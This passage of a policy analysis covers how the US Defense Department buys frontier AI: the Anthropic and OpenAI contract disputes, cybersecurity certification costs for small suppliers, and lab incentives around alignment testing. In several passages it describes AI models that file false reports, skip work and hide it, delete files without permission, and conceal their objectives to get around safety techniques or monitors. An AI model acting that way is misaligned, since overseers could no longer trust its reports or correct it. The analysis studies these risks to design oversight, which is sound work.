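| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and DoD policy |
| Who interprets the limits | The vendor would keep the power to enforce them | Mainly the government |
| Vendor's control after deployment | None over a deployed version | Runs and updates safety software in the cloud |

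Tillipman thinks the most important difference is who interprets the limits. If an officer and OpenAI disagree about whether a use is lawful, the officer can go ahead based on DoD's interpretation, and OpenAI can dispute it months later. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which should protect against later changes such as a new version of Directive 3000.09. But outsiders can't tell how this would work without the full text. DoD might have to follow an old directive for OpenAI's model and a new one for everyone else's.

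Tillipman reports that on March 2, after a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment that bars DoD from "intentionally" using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

The word "intentionally" leaves a gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone who has been in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the result includes detailed profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst intended to investigate the dealer, so DoD could argue that the surveillance of the Americans was incidental. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like this one, or requiring some further process when they occur. The contract could, for example, require DoD to log such profiles and get a lawyer's approval before anyone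 uses them.

OpenAI relies heavily on its technical safeguards. It says it can run and update classifiers (programs that check how people use the model) and independently verify that DoD respects the limits. These safeguards could stop a prohibited use before it happens, which a lawsuit can't do. But Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

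It is unclear what would happen if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use. The contract allows any lawful use, so DoD could demand that OpenAI change the software, and the January memo suggests that it would. Altman has told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, and hopes DoD will work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". His comments make the safeguards sound like something DoD tolerates as long as it wants the model.

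In principle, OpenAI has more power to interrupt the military than Anthropic did, because it runs software around its model and can update it, while Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition, that control could count as an ability to manipulate the product. DoD has not treated it that way, presumably because OpenAI accepted the contract term. This suggests that a vendor's willingness to agree matters more to DoD than how much technical control the vendor has.

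### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's strongest argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, who can change the rules on military force, but don't elect Anthropic's management. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Amodei wrote that DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions. Letting each supplier add its own rules could also mean that an officer working with eight companies' models has to remember eight different lists of prohibited uses.

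A supplier's veto during an operation would be dangerous. Suppose a ship's crew faces a drone swarm too large for people to approve each shot, and the contract bans lethal autonomous use. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that DoD call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer to loosen the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, a crew with 20 seconds to respond could not use an exception that required a phone call.

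Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised concerns about the vendor's reliability. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing DoD's supply of AI during an active conflict.

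These arguments give DoD good reason to refuse a contract with limits it can't accept, but they are weaker as a defense of the designation. A limit both sides know about when they sign is different from a switch the vendor can flip during a battle, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

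Tillipman shares the government's doubt that suppliers should settle these questions, but thinks contracts shouldn't settle them either. The parties changed the surveillance terms within days because employees protested and users boycotted OpenAI, and the public learned of the new wording from a chief executive's social media posts. The parties can change the terms again just as quickly. The government is also both a party to the contract and the first, and often the only, interpreter of what is lawful.

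Ending the contract wouldn't solve this, because by the time a vendor discovers a prohibited use and withdraws its model, the use has already happened. In her view, the overhaul of the federal procurement rules adds to the problem because it leaves fewer standard protections, so more depends on what each vendor manages to negotiate. She wants Congress and the courts to answer questions about domestic surveillance and lethal targeting.

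Her argument is convincing for limits on use. If DoD breaks a limit on surveillance, the people harmed are Americans who didn't sign the contract and may never hear about it. The vendor is supposed to protect them, but it risks losing a customer if it tries. A law would give Congress, and perhaps the people affected, a way to object without relying on the vendor. But Congress is slower than a contract negotiation, so a vendor's limits may be the only specific ones in force until it acts.

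The argument applies less to an alignment requirement. If a model files false reports, DoD suffers the harm and can also reject the model or stop paying for it. Contracts are well suited to duties that a powerful buyer wants a supplier to perform. DoD may still choose not to enforce the requirement, and secrecy remains a problem, since Congress can't ask why DoD ignored a failed test if it doesn't know that the contract required the test.

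### Demanding alignment without limits on use

A buyer who rejects a vendor's limits on use can still require the model to be aligned, and arguably has more reason to. If DoD lets a model perform more kinds of dangerous tasks, it depends more on the model following orders and reporting honestly. For example, a model with no restrictions on targeting is much more dangerous if it sometimes hides its mistakes.

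DoD's own case against Anthropic includes worries of this kind. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden biases and of a model whose behavior could degrade or change during operations. Some of these are alignment problems, and DoD could examine them by testing each version before using it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not explain why such testing would be insufficient. It might be, for good reasons that include evaluation awareness, but those reasons apply to every lab's models. If DoD takes these dangers seriously, it should ask all its AI vendors for evidence about them.

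NSPM-11 is similar in that it calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The Banks and Gillibrand bill is similar too, since none of the disclosure duties that Vincent describes would give vendors a say in how DoD uses a model.

The same kind of technical measure can enforce either the user's instructions or the vendor's policy. Suppose an analyst gives a model permission to read a database but not to change it. A program that blocks deletions then enforces the analyst's own instruction, and DoD should want to keep it. A program that blocks searches for Americans might instead enforce the vendor's policy. A contract that required the vendor to remove all "constraints" could eliminate both programs. A better contract would require the vendor to list every safeguard, state whose instructions each one enforces, and let DoD switch off only those that enforce the vendor's own policy.

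Training is harder to separate because labs use it both to make models refuse some requests and to make them honest about their work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to provide suitable access. This suggests that a lab can at least change what a government customer gets. But training away refusals may also change other behavior, since models that learned to cheat during training have gone on to misbehave in other ways. DoD should therefore repeat its tests for false reporting and unauthorized actions on any version with fewer refusals.

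Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons shows another overlap, because it was partly a warning about the product. Amodei wrote that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". DoD could refuse to give the lab a veto over such uses and still require it, by contract, to list the uses it has not tested or considers unreliable, with its evidence. An official who went ahead with a listed use would have to sign a written explanation, which DoD would keep with the weapon's approval under Directive 3000.09. The military would make the final decision, and Congress would have a record of what the lab had told the military.

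## What the rules cost small suppliers

Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for a company of any size, so a 12-person company that builds a military product on a frontier lab's model may struggle to afford documentation that the lab can easily afford, such as a record of which uses of the model have been tested. DoD doesn't yet impose alignment requirements with measurable costs, so the best evidence comes from CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program.

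### Why the same requirement weighs more on a small firm

In its 2024 CMMC rule, the Department of Defense estimated what a supplier would spend over three years on an outside Level 2 assessment and its yearly affirmations. The table applies those estimates to two suppliers, one with $2 million a year in defense revenue and one with $2 billion.

| | $2 million a year | $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
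| Official cost over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Defense revenue over three years | $6 million | $6 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 1.7% | 0.002% |

The assessment costs the smaller firm almost 900 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the larger firm. If the smaller firm has a 10 percent profit margin, the assessment takes about 17 percent of its profit. The larger firm probably has several networks that need assessing, but even 20 assessments at full price would cost it 0.04 percent of its revenue.

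The cost barely changes with size because both firms need evidence for the same 110 requirements. The small firm's network is simpler, so it pays the assessor about $21,000 less. Its other costs are higher, about $73,000 compared with $66,000. DoD assumes the small firm will hire outside specialists at $260 an hour for work that a larger company gives to its own IT staff at $36 to $97. The small firm's director also spends 122 hours on the assessment, compared with 68 for the larger company's. At Level 1, which has only 15 basic requirements, the small firm pays more in total, $5,977 a year compared with $4,042.

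Small firms also have to pay for compliance before they can recover the money. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a supplier with fixed-price contracts can recover these costs only by raising its future bids. A company that wants its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid, while established suppliers already have compliant networks. DoD says it wants more new suppliers, so the timing of these costs may hurt the department more than their size.

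### The cost of proving compliance and the cost of complying

The official estimates cover only the cost of proving compliance. DoD left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because its contracts had obliged suppliers to meet them by the end of 2017. It also assumed that every company would pass on its first attempt.

Leaving the older duties out of the cost is legally fair. A supplier that never installed multi-factor authentication has saved money by breaking its contract, and may have underbid a competitor that did install it. But an owner deciding whether to stay in defense work considers the total cost, and many suppliers still have much of it to pay. According to CSIS, DoD's Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the standards.

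DoD had to count the cost of meeting Level 3's extra requirements because they were new. For a larger company, it expected them to cost $21.1 million up front and $4.12 million a year, compared with about $39,000 for the assessment. These amounts aren't typical, because Level 3 protects the most sensitive programs. But an alignment requirement would also be new, so a full estimate of its cost would have to include the staff, logging and test systems that suppliers don't have yet.

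In July 2026, the federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that each certification costs a small firm up to $593,800 in total if it needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. The higher figure would take nearly 10 percent of such a firm's revenue over three years. The SBA did not explain how it calculated these figures, and it published them in a press release praising DoD for suspending the outside assessments.

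Even if the numbers are right, they are a weak argument for that suspension, because a firm that assesses itself would still pay about 65 percent as much as one that needs an outside assessor. DoD might save suppliers more by reducing paperwork. Cummings reports that for universities, managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures.

Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, told reporters that SBA data suggested the later phases of CMMC could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. This is the largest figure in the debate and the hardest to check, because the SBA's press release doesn't include it and the calculation behind it doesn't appear to be public.

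DoD expected 56,689 small firms to need an outside Level 2 assessment, according to a copy of its table published by the compliance vendor Lazarus Alliance. At the official price, together they would pay about $2 billion a year. The $7 billion figure is three and a half times that, so it probably includes the cost of security measures that suppliers were already required to take. If so, the suspension saves them far less than $7 billion, because they must still take those measures.

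### Whether there were enough assessors

Davies also said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that only about 100 assessors could do them. These figures overstate the shortage. DoD's table lists 76,598 companies of all sizes that would need an outside Level 2 assessment. The 100 assessors are organizations, most of which can send out more than one person. According to GAO, there were 92 of these organizations and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025.

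DoD assumed that an assessment would take a week, with three people at a small firm and five at a larger one. Assessing all 76,598 companies every three years would therefore take about 90,000 person-weeks a year. If all 633 assessors did nothing else for 48 weeks a year, they could supply about 30,000.

DoD planned to phase in the assessments. In its cost estimates, it assumed about 2,600 outside assessments in the program's second year, which would take roughly 9,000 person-weeks. The existing assessors could have handled that, but the full program would have needed about three times as many assessors. Demand could have grown faster than DoD planned, since some main contractors were already asking their suppliers for certificates.

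Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* disputes that there was a shortage of assessors and counts enough for about 255 teams in April 2026. Summit 7 sells compliance services, so it benefits if the program continues. Even if its count is right, 255 teams each assessing one company a week would complete about 12,000 assessments a year, less than half of what the full program needed.

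ExecutiveGov describes one small cybersecurity firm's frustration with long waits for assessors. One firm's experience can't show how long the average supplier waited, or whether suppliers waited because there were too few assessors or because too many suppliers had started late. Figures on waiting times would help answer these questions, but DoD doesn't seem to have published any.

### Whether suppliers left because of CMMC

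The claim that CMMC drove firms out of defense work has the least evidence. Davies's suspension memo, quoted in The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, described costs and delays as "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out". The SBA wrote that many firms had left or considered leaving, without separating the two. GAO listed departures as a risk in March 2026 but did not measure them.

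Many firms may have left because of CMMC, but none of these sources counts them or separates them from firms that closed, were sold or lost a contract for other reasons. The claim is also harder to prove because officials blamed the outside assessments before they had become a general requirement. Any firm that had already left over them did so in anticipation, or because a main contractor or a DoD office asked for a certificate early.

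From 2019 to 2021, DoD awarded contracts with the cybersecurity clause to about 31,000 companies a year, three quarters of them small (Department of Defense, 2024). DoD could use its own records to count how many small firms with such contracts stopped winning contracts after CMMC began in November 2025, and compare them with similar firms whose contracts lacked the clause. The comparison would miss subcontractors, which don't receive their contracts from DoD.

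DoD may also have useful evidence in the responses to its review of CMMC. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that they run to more than 10,000 pages. But companies that had already left the defense market had little reason to respond.

### Vouching for another company's model

Alignment rules would probably affect far fewer small firms than CMMC, DoD's cybersecurity certification program, but some of those firms would find compliance harder. A machine shop seeking CMMC certification controls its own network and can fix what an assessor finds. A 12-person company that sells DoD software for searching satellite images might rent the underlying model from a frontier lab through the cloud. It couldn't inspect the model's training data or find out which behavior the lab rewarded. If its contract guaranteed that the model reports its searches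 truthfully, the company would have promised something that depends largely on the lab.

The company could try to pass this duty to the lab through a flow-down clause, but a lab with millions of customers may refuse to change its standard terms for a customer with 12 employees. The company would then have to find another model or accept the risk itself. If it unknowingly gave DoD a false test report from the lab, it probably wouldn't be guilty of fraud, but it could still be in breach of contract and have to fix a model that it can't retrain.

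Organizations that rely on cloud services already have a milder version of this problem. Cummings points out that some cybersecurity requirements assume a company runs its own computers, so a small cloud customer can't meet them or has to get evidence of compliance from its provider.

Main contractors could add to the burden on small suppliers by applying the clause too widely. They have done this with CMMC Level 2, a practice CSIS compares to buying insurance. A cautious main contractor might demand alignment evidence even from a subcontractor that uses a model only to draft invoices.

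The company could test the finished product itself, but the number of runs depends on the failure rate it has to rule out, not on the company's size. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, it needs 299 runs without a failure. If an outside specialist spent an hour checking each run at DoD's assumed rate of $260 an hour, the test would cost about $78,000. Repeating it every two months for a new version of the model would cost about $467,000 a year, or 23 percent of revenue for a company that earns $2 million. A validated AI monitor could do most of the checking for much less.

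### Exempting small contracts

The simplest way to limit the cost to small suppliers is to exempt those below a certain size. The $100 million threshold in the Banks and Gillibrand bill would exempt most small companies, and the 500-user threshold in Section 1533 would exempt many small products.

But both would also exempt the 12-person company if it won a $3 million contract for software that helps 40 operators choose targets for drones. A threshold based on contract value also gives suppliers a reason to split one large contract into several small ones.

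DoD could instead base the threshold on how much harm the system could do before a person checks its work, much as CMMC levels depend on how sensitive a supplier's information is. But officials would then have to classify every use, and DoD's inconsistent labeling of protected information suggests they would make mistakes. A nervous official might put every system in the strictest category.

### Making the developer responsible

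DoD could also place every duty about the model on the lab that trained it. The lab knows the most about the model and can test it once for all its customers, but its results may not apply to what a small company builds with the model. For example, the lab might show that its model reports truthfully when it has enough time to search every image. If the company then instructs the model to finish within ten minutes, the model might skip images and hide that it did. DoD would receive a bad product even though the lab's evidence was accurate.

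The company should therefore remain responsible for what it controls, such as the instructions, tools and permissions it gives the model and the logs it keeps. A company that uses an open model may need more help, because the model's developer may have no obligation to provide evidence to anyone.

Where a model's developer has evidence, small companies should be able to reuse it. DoD could post the test results for each version of a model in its supplier database for them to look up. DoD should collect these results itself, since it has more bargaining power than a small customer and already has direct agreements with several developers.

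Suppose 50 companies build products on the same model. If each ran the full $78,000 test, they would spend $3.9 million in total. One full test of the model, plus a short test of 59 runs on each product, would cost about $850,000. But 59 runs without a failure show only that a product's failure rate is below about 5 percent. If a company's instructions had raised the rate to 3 percent, its product would still have about a 17 percent chance of passing. Short tests are good enough for a product that drafts maintenance schedules, but the drone software needs the full test.

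CMMC might have allowed something similar. Summit 7's *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) argues that the original rule would have certified IT service providers and let their customers inherit the results, and that dropping this idea made every customer repeat the work. Summit 7 has a commercial interest here too, but duplicated work is still a real cost.

### Testing or paying on the supplier's behalf

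The Department of Defense (DoD) could run the full tests itself and charge small companies nothing. For CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program, DoD concluded that it couldn't inspect about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors on site every three years. Far fewer companies are likely to supply AI for tasks like targeting, so DoD could realistically test all of those products. It also has the classified tasks and cleared staff that a small company lacks.

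A long queue for DoD's tests would hurt small companies most because they have less other income while they wait. DoD's existing help for small suppliers suggests that it can expand advice more easily than technical services. GAO reports that 21,535 companies had joined DoD's free cybersecurity advice program by July 2025, while a pilot that offers small companies a secure cloud had 75 participants. DoD could set itself a deadline for each test and, if it missed the deadline, let people use the product for tasks where they check all of its work.

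DoD would also have to act promptly on any serious failure its testers found, because knowingly paying in full for a failed product would weaken a later fraud case.

The remaining option is to fund suppliers. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that small contractors could repay through their contract prices and that the government could partly forgive if they perform well. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programs that list CMMC compliance as eligible. Such funding would help new suppliers that have to pay for compliance before they can bid.

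A cybersecurity subsidy can reward companies that put off work they were already required to do. This is less of a concern for alignment tests, which would be a new duty. But if only a few evaluators can run the tests, they may raise their fees and absorb part of the subsidy. A subsidy also wouldn't give a small company access to the lab's training records or persuade the lab to sign a clause.

A limit on liability would do more for that problem. According to Cummings, the universities asked DoD to protect organizations that follow its published guidance and document reasonable diligence. DoD could similarly agree not to hold a small company liable for a lab's false test report if the company passed it on in good faith. The company should lose this protection if it sees the model file false reports in its own product and doesn't tell DoD. DoD should also require the company to check a small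 random sample of the product's work each month, because otherwise the company could keep its protection by never looking for false reports.

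## What these rules give frontier labs a reason to do

A frontier lab can afford alignment tests far more easily than a 12-person company that builds on the lab's model, but it has less to lose by walking away from DoD. Its response to an alignment requirement will depend on what DoD can offer or take away, and on whether careful testing leaves the lab better off.

### What defense work is worth to a lab

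OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the ceiling of its 2025 DoD agreement, every day and a half, and $2.0 million, roughly what DoD had committed by March 2026, every 21 minutes. OpenAI may have other DoD revenue, but DoD would have to spend $2.5 billion a year with the company to supply even 5 percent of its revenue.

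Ordinary contract penalties are therefore weak. If DoD paid the full $200 million in equal monthly installments over two years and cut one of them by 10 percent for a missing test report, OpenAI would lose about $830,000 in a month when it took in over $4 billion.

Direct revenue is only part of what a defense contract is worth to a lab, though. A successful prototype can lead to a production award without a new competition, and a lab with access to classified networks can win work that other labs can't. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court in March 2026 that the company's annualized public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years (filings summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). A lab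 whose other sales have stalled may value this growth more. OpenAI's have been flat for two months, which Forlini (2026) links to its newest model in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

Exclusion puts much more money at risk than any single agreement is worth. After DoD designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Ramasamy predicted an immediate loss of over $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected DoD contracts. But Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling of its DoD agreement. Most of the feared loss was in business outside DoD. One partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, and a financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract.

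Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for help, and it was more reassuring to its customers. Its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of DoD contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Both accounts can be right, because Hegseth had announced a far wider ban than DoD's letter imposed, and nervous customers might have acted on the announcement. In April, the D.C. Circuit called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported.

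Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June, according to Particle News, and Landymore reports that the company raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever. This growth doesn't show that the threat was empty, because a court blocked the government's broadest measures on March 26 and nobody observed the effect of a full ban. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute.

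The prospectus for that offering is more cautious than the executives' statements. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its reputation could suffer however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. Neither article gives a figure for what the designation has cost so far.

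An outstanding model gives a lab bargaining power, and DoD has the least leverage over the lab when its own staff most want the model. When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said DoD had many other vendors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the court.

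### One model, two models or none

The simplest way for a lab to respond to a requirement is to meet it in every model it sells. Labs have good reason to do this when commercial customers want the same thing. Banks, for example, don't want an AI agent that claims to have finished work it skipped, so commercial sales alone could cover the cost of better training against false reports.

Labs have more reason to build a separate version for the government when it wants something different from what commercial customers get. Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that can't intervene, while the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

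A separate government version lets a lab meet military needs without changing its commercial model. But fewer people use it, so rare failures take longer to appear. Suppose a failure happens once in a million tasks. A commercial model that handles 100 million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily, while a government version that handles 10,000 would produce about one every 100 days. The lab might fix the problem in its commercial model before any military user had seen it, and forget to fix the government version.

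A contract that covers only "the delivered version" would not require the lab to pass on what it learns from its other models. S. 4656, the Senate bill on AI incident reports, would avoid this because its reporting duty covers every model the contractor develops.

The bill's breadth may also lead some labs to stop selling to DoD. A lab with $2 million in committed DoD money would have to report on its whole business. If the extra staff and legal work cost $5 million a year, the lab would stay only if it expected much larger contracts later. A lab that sells directly to DoD could also switch to selling through a reseller, which might free it from reporting because the bill has no flow-down rule.

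Which labs leave matters as much as how many leave. A careful lab that expects to find many problems faces a heavier reporting burden than one that rarely looks, so a badly designed reporting requirement could drive the careful lab out first.

### Asking for a rule the lab already meets

A lab that stays in the market can try to shape the requirement. CNN (2026) reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in March 2026 that governments should work with labs like OpenAI that enforce safety standards, instead of companies with fewer protections. That may well be good policy, but it would also send business to OpenAI.

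Labs' interests would diverge once DoD had to choose the tests. Going by Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI would gain from a standard that tested for cheating, and Google from one that gave more weight to resisting hidden instructions from attackers. A rule that vendors must run safety software in their own cloud would favor OpenAI over a company whose model runs on DoD's computers. Each lab could make an honest safety argument for the rule that suits it.

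DoD needs the labs' advice because the labs know how their models fail. It could limit the bias in that advice by having an outside evaluator choose the tests, and by publishing each lab's proposed tests next to the results its models already get on them.

Besides lobbying, a lab might invest early in meeting a standard, hoping to profit when it becomes compulsory. The law firm Freshfields recommended this in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (January 2026). It argued that companies that complied early with DoD's cybersecurity rules gained a valuable competitive edge, and that the same would happen with AI. It also thought DoD was unlikely to abandon CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program. Six months later, DoD suspended the program's outside assessments, so suppliers that had already paid for one lost much of their advantage over those that had waited. That gives labs a reason to hesitate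 before building an expensive test program for DoD.

### The lab that looks harder reports more

The Senate bills would require labs to report "concerning" behavior they discover, but not to look for it. Suppose two labs have models that each deceive users in 0.1 percent of runs. The first lab runs 10,000 tests and finds about ten cases. The second runs 500 and has a 61 percent chance of finding none. An official comparing the number of reports would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first lab's model is more dangerous.

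The lab's own decision can be written as a comparison of costs. An extra test is worthwhile for the lab if

d × (B + H − R) > T

T is the cost of the test, and d is the chance that it reveals a reportable problem. B is what the lab gains by fixing the problem early, H is the expected cost to the lab if someone else finds it later, and R is the cost of reporting it, including staff time, closer scrutiny and perhaps lost contracts.

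Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 20 percent chance of finding something, and that B is $2 million, H is $1 million and R is $4 million. The lab can expect to lose $200,000 from what the test might reveal, plus the cost of running it, so it doesn't run the test. If R were only $1 million, the lab would gain $400,000 on average from what the test might reveal, which is twice what the test costs.

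A penalty for hiding problems can make this worse if it is the only rule. Without the penalty, a dishonest lab would run the test, because it could secretly fix whatever it found, avoid R and gain $600,000 on average. A heavy penalty for concealment removes that option, so the lab's cheapest legal choice is not to test. DoD would receive no report in either case, but without the test the model would also keep its fault.

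The effect is smaller where commercial customers care about the failure. If the lab could lose a large banking client over a false report, B might be $20 million and the lab would test regardless of DoD's rules. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for failures that appear only in military work, which are the ones DoD most needs to know about.

The word "concerning" gives labs another way to report less. If a model claims to have searched images it never opened, engineers could record the case as deception or as an ordinary software error, and the lab would have to report it to DoD only if they called it deception. Over time, a lab might train its staff to prefer "software error" without anyone deciding to hide anything.

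Labs sometimes publish unflattering findings. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The disclosure gives no failure rates, but it implies that reports to DoD could become rarer because models hide their behavior better, even if every lab tests as hard as before.

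### Making it worthwhile to look

DoD could first require every vendor to run the same minimum set of tests and report how many runs it made and how many failed. If a lab reported ten failures in 10,000 runs, DoD could be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.17 percent. For a lab with no failures in only 500 runs, that upper limit would be about 0.6 percent. If DoD compared vendors by these limits instead of by the number of failures they reported, the lab that tested more would rightly look better.

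Minimum tests cover only the failures that DoD thought of in advance. To find others, labs have to explore freely, and they will explore more if honest reports don't count against them. Aviation has used this approach since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't fine or suspend pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

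The FAA's similar program for companies shows how such protection can go wrong. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days. An FAA inspector accepted the disclosure anyway. After FAA whistleblowers reported this, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A lab should likewise lose its protection if it reports that its model deletes files without permission but leaves the model running unchanged.

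The comparison with aviation has limits. Many things besides the reporting system have made flying safer. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous by removing the name from a report, but DoD could easily guess which of a handful of labs had sent one. Defense cybersecurity offers even weaker evidence, because the credit Aero Turbine received for reporting itself doesn't show that other companies will do the same.

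A workable clause would protect a lab from payment cuts and bad performance ratings over a problem it found outside the required tests, provided it reported the problem within seven days and agreed on a plan to fix it. DoD could still restrict the model. The reports should go first to a safety office that doesn't award contracts. Under S. 4656, DoD would forward them to the contracting officer, who needs to know about the danger but also helps decide whether the lab gets more work.

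With these terms in place, a severe penalty for concealment makes sense. The required tests prevent a lab from avoiding the penalty by never looking for problems, and the protection for reporting gives the lab more reason to disclose what it finds than to hide it. DoD could audit a random sample of the lab's test logs to check that engineers hadn't recorded deception as ordinary errors.

### When a rival will accept less

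Labs also watch what their competitors agree to. On February 27, 2026, the day DoD's deadline for Anthropic expired, Altman wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's main limits, and that it opposed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons and wanted people involved in high-stakes automated decisions. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that DoD also insisted that OpenAI and Google accept "all lawful purposes", and that Elon Musk's xAI had recently done so.

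A few hours before OpenAI announced its own agreement, Altman told employees that the government would let the company build its own safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Tillipman recounts that Altman later conceded the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Altman also urged the government to drop Anthropic's designation, according to CNN, even though that punishment had opened the way for OpenAI's deal.

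Altman then said there would be at least one other company, "which I assume will be xAI", that would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want". Business Today (2026) connects the remark to xAI's deal to deploy its models for classified work. The remark is a competitor's prediction and poor evidence of what xAI agreed to. But it shows that OpenAI's chief executive expected to lose business to a company with fewer safeguards, and a lab that expects this may weaken its own safeguards before any rival does.

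Two things limited the pressure. Axios reported that officials did not see xAI's model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude, so a willingness to accept any terms couldn't make up for a weaker product. Refusing also won Anthropic some customers. According to Tillipman, a boycott by OpenAI's users helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Consumers can reward a lab for a public stand on surveillance, but they probably won't notice whether it ran 500 or 10,000 tests on a military model.

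Suppose two labs compete for DoD work that yields $100 million in profit before safeguard costs, and a safeguard costs each lab $10 million. If both keep the safeguard or both drop it, they split the work equally. If only one drops it, DoD gives that lab 80 percent of the work because its model is faster and interrupts users less. The table shows each lab's profit in millions of dollars.

| | Lab B keeps the safeguard | Lab B drops it |
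|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the safeguard | A: 40, B: 40 | A: 10, B: 80 |
| Lab A drops it | A: 80, B: 10 | A: 50, B: 50 |

Whatever lab B does, lab A earns more by dropping the safeguard. Both labs also earn more if they both drop it than if they both keep it, so they have no financial reason to agree to keep it. When they drop it, DoD gets less reliable models. If a rule required both labs to keep the safeguard, each would earn $40 million, and a lab that wanted to keep it anyway would no longer see its earnings fall to $10 million.

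The outcome depends as much on DoD's preference as on the labs. If DoD gave 80 percent of the work to the lab with the safeguard, that lab would earn $70 million and its rival $20 million. Competition would then improve the models without any rule.

A common rule removes the advantage of accepting weaker standards only if no vendor can negotiate an exemption. The rule has to name the tests and cover Other Transactions and resellers as well as standard contracts. If each office can tailor the language, as under DoD's neutrality guidance, a lab could look for the office with the easiest version. DoD should also tell all vendors when it waives a test for one of them. The text of its eight classified agreements is secret, so a lab can't check whether a rival got easier terms and may assume it did.

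DoD has already shown that it can impose a common term, "any lawful use," which stops labs from competing on how the military may use their models. A common set of honesty tests could also stop them from competing by dropping safeguards.

### Whether the effects reach commercial models

If DoD's requirements also change what commercial customers get, as Schoemaker expected, they will probably do so by improving how models are trained. A lab that learned how to stop its model from lying about unfinished image searches would probably use the method in its next commercial model too, because it had already paid for the research. Commercial customers would not get DoD's cleared testers or detailed logs of military work.

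A buyer that supplies well under 1 percent of a lab's revenue can't expect the lab to redesign its main product. A separate version like Claude Gov avoids that redesign and also protects commercial users if DoD asks for weaker safeguards.

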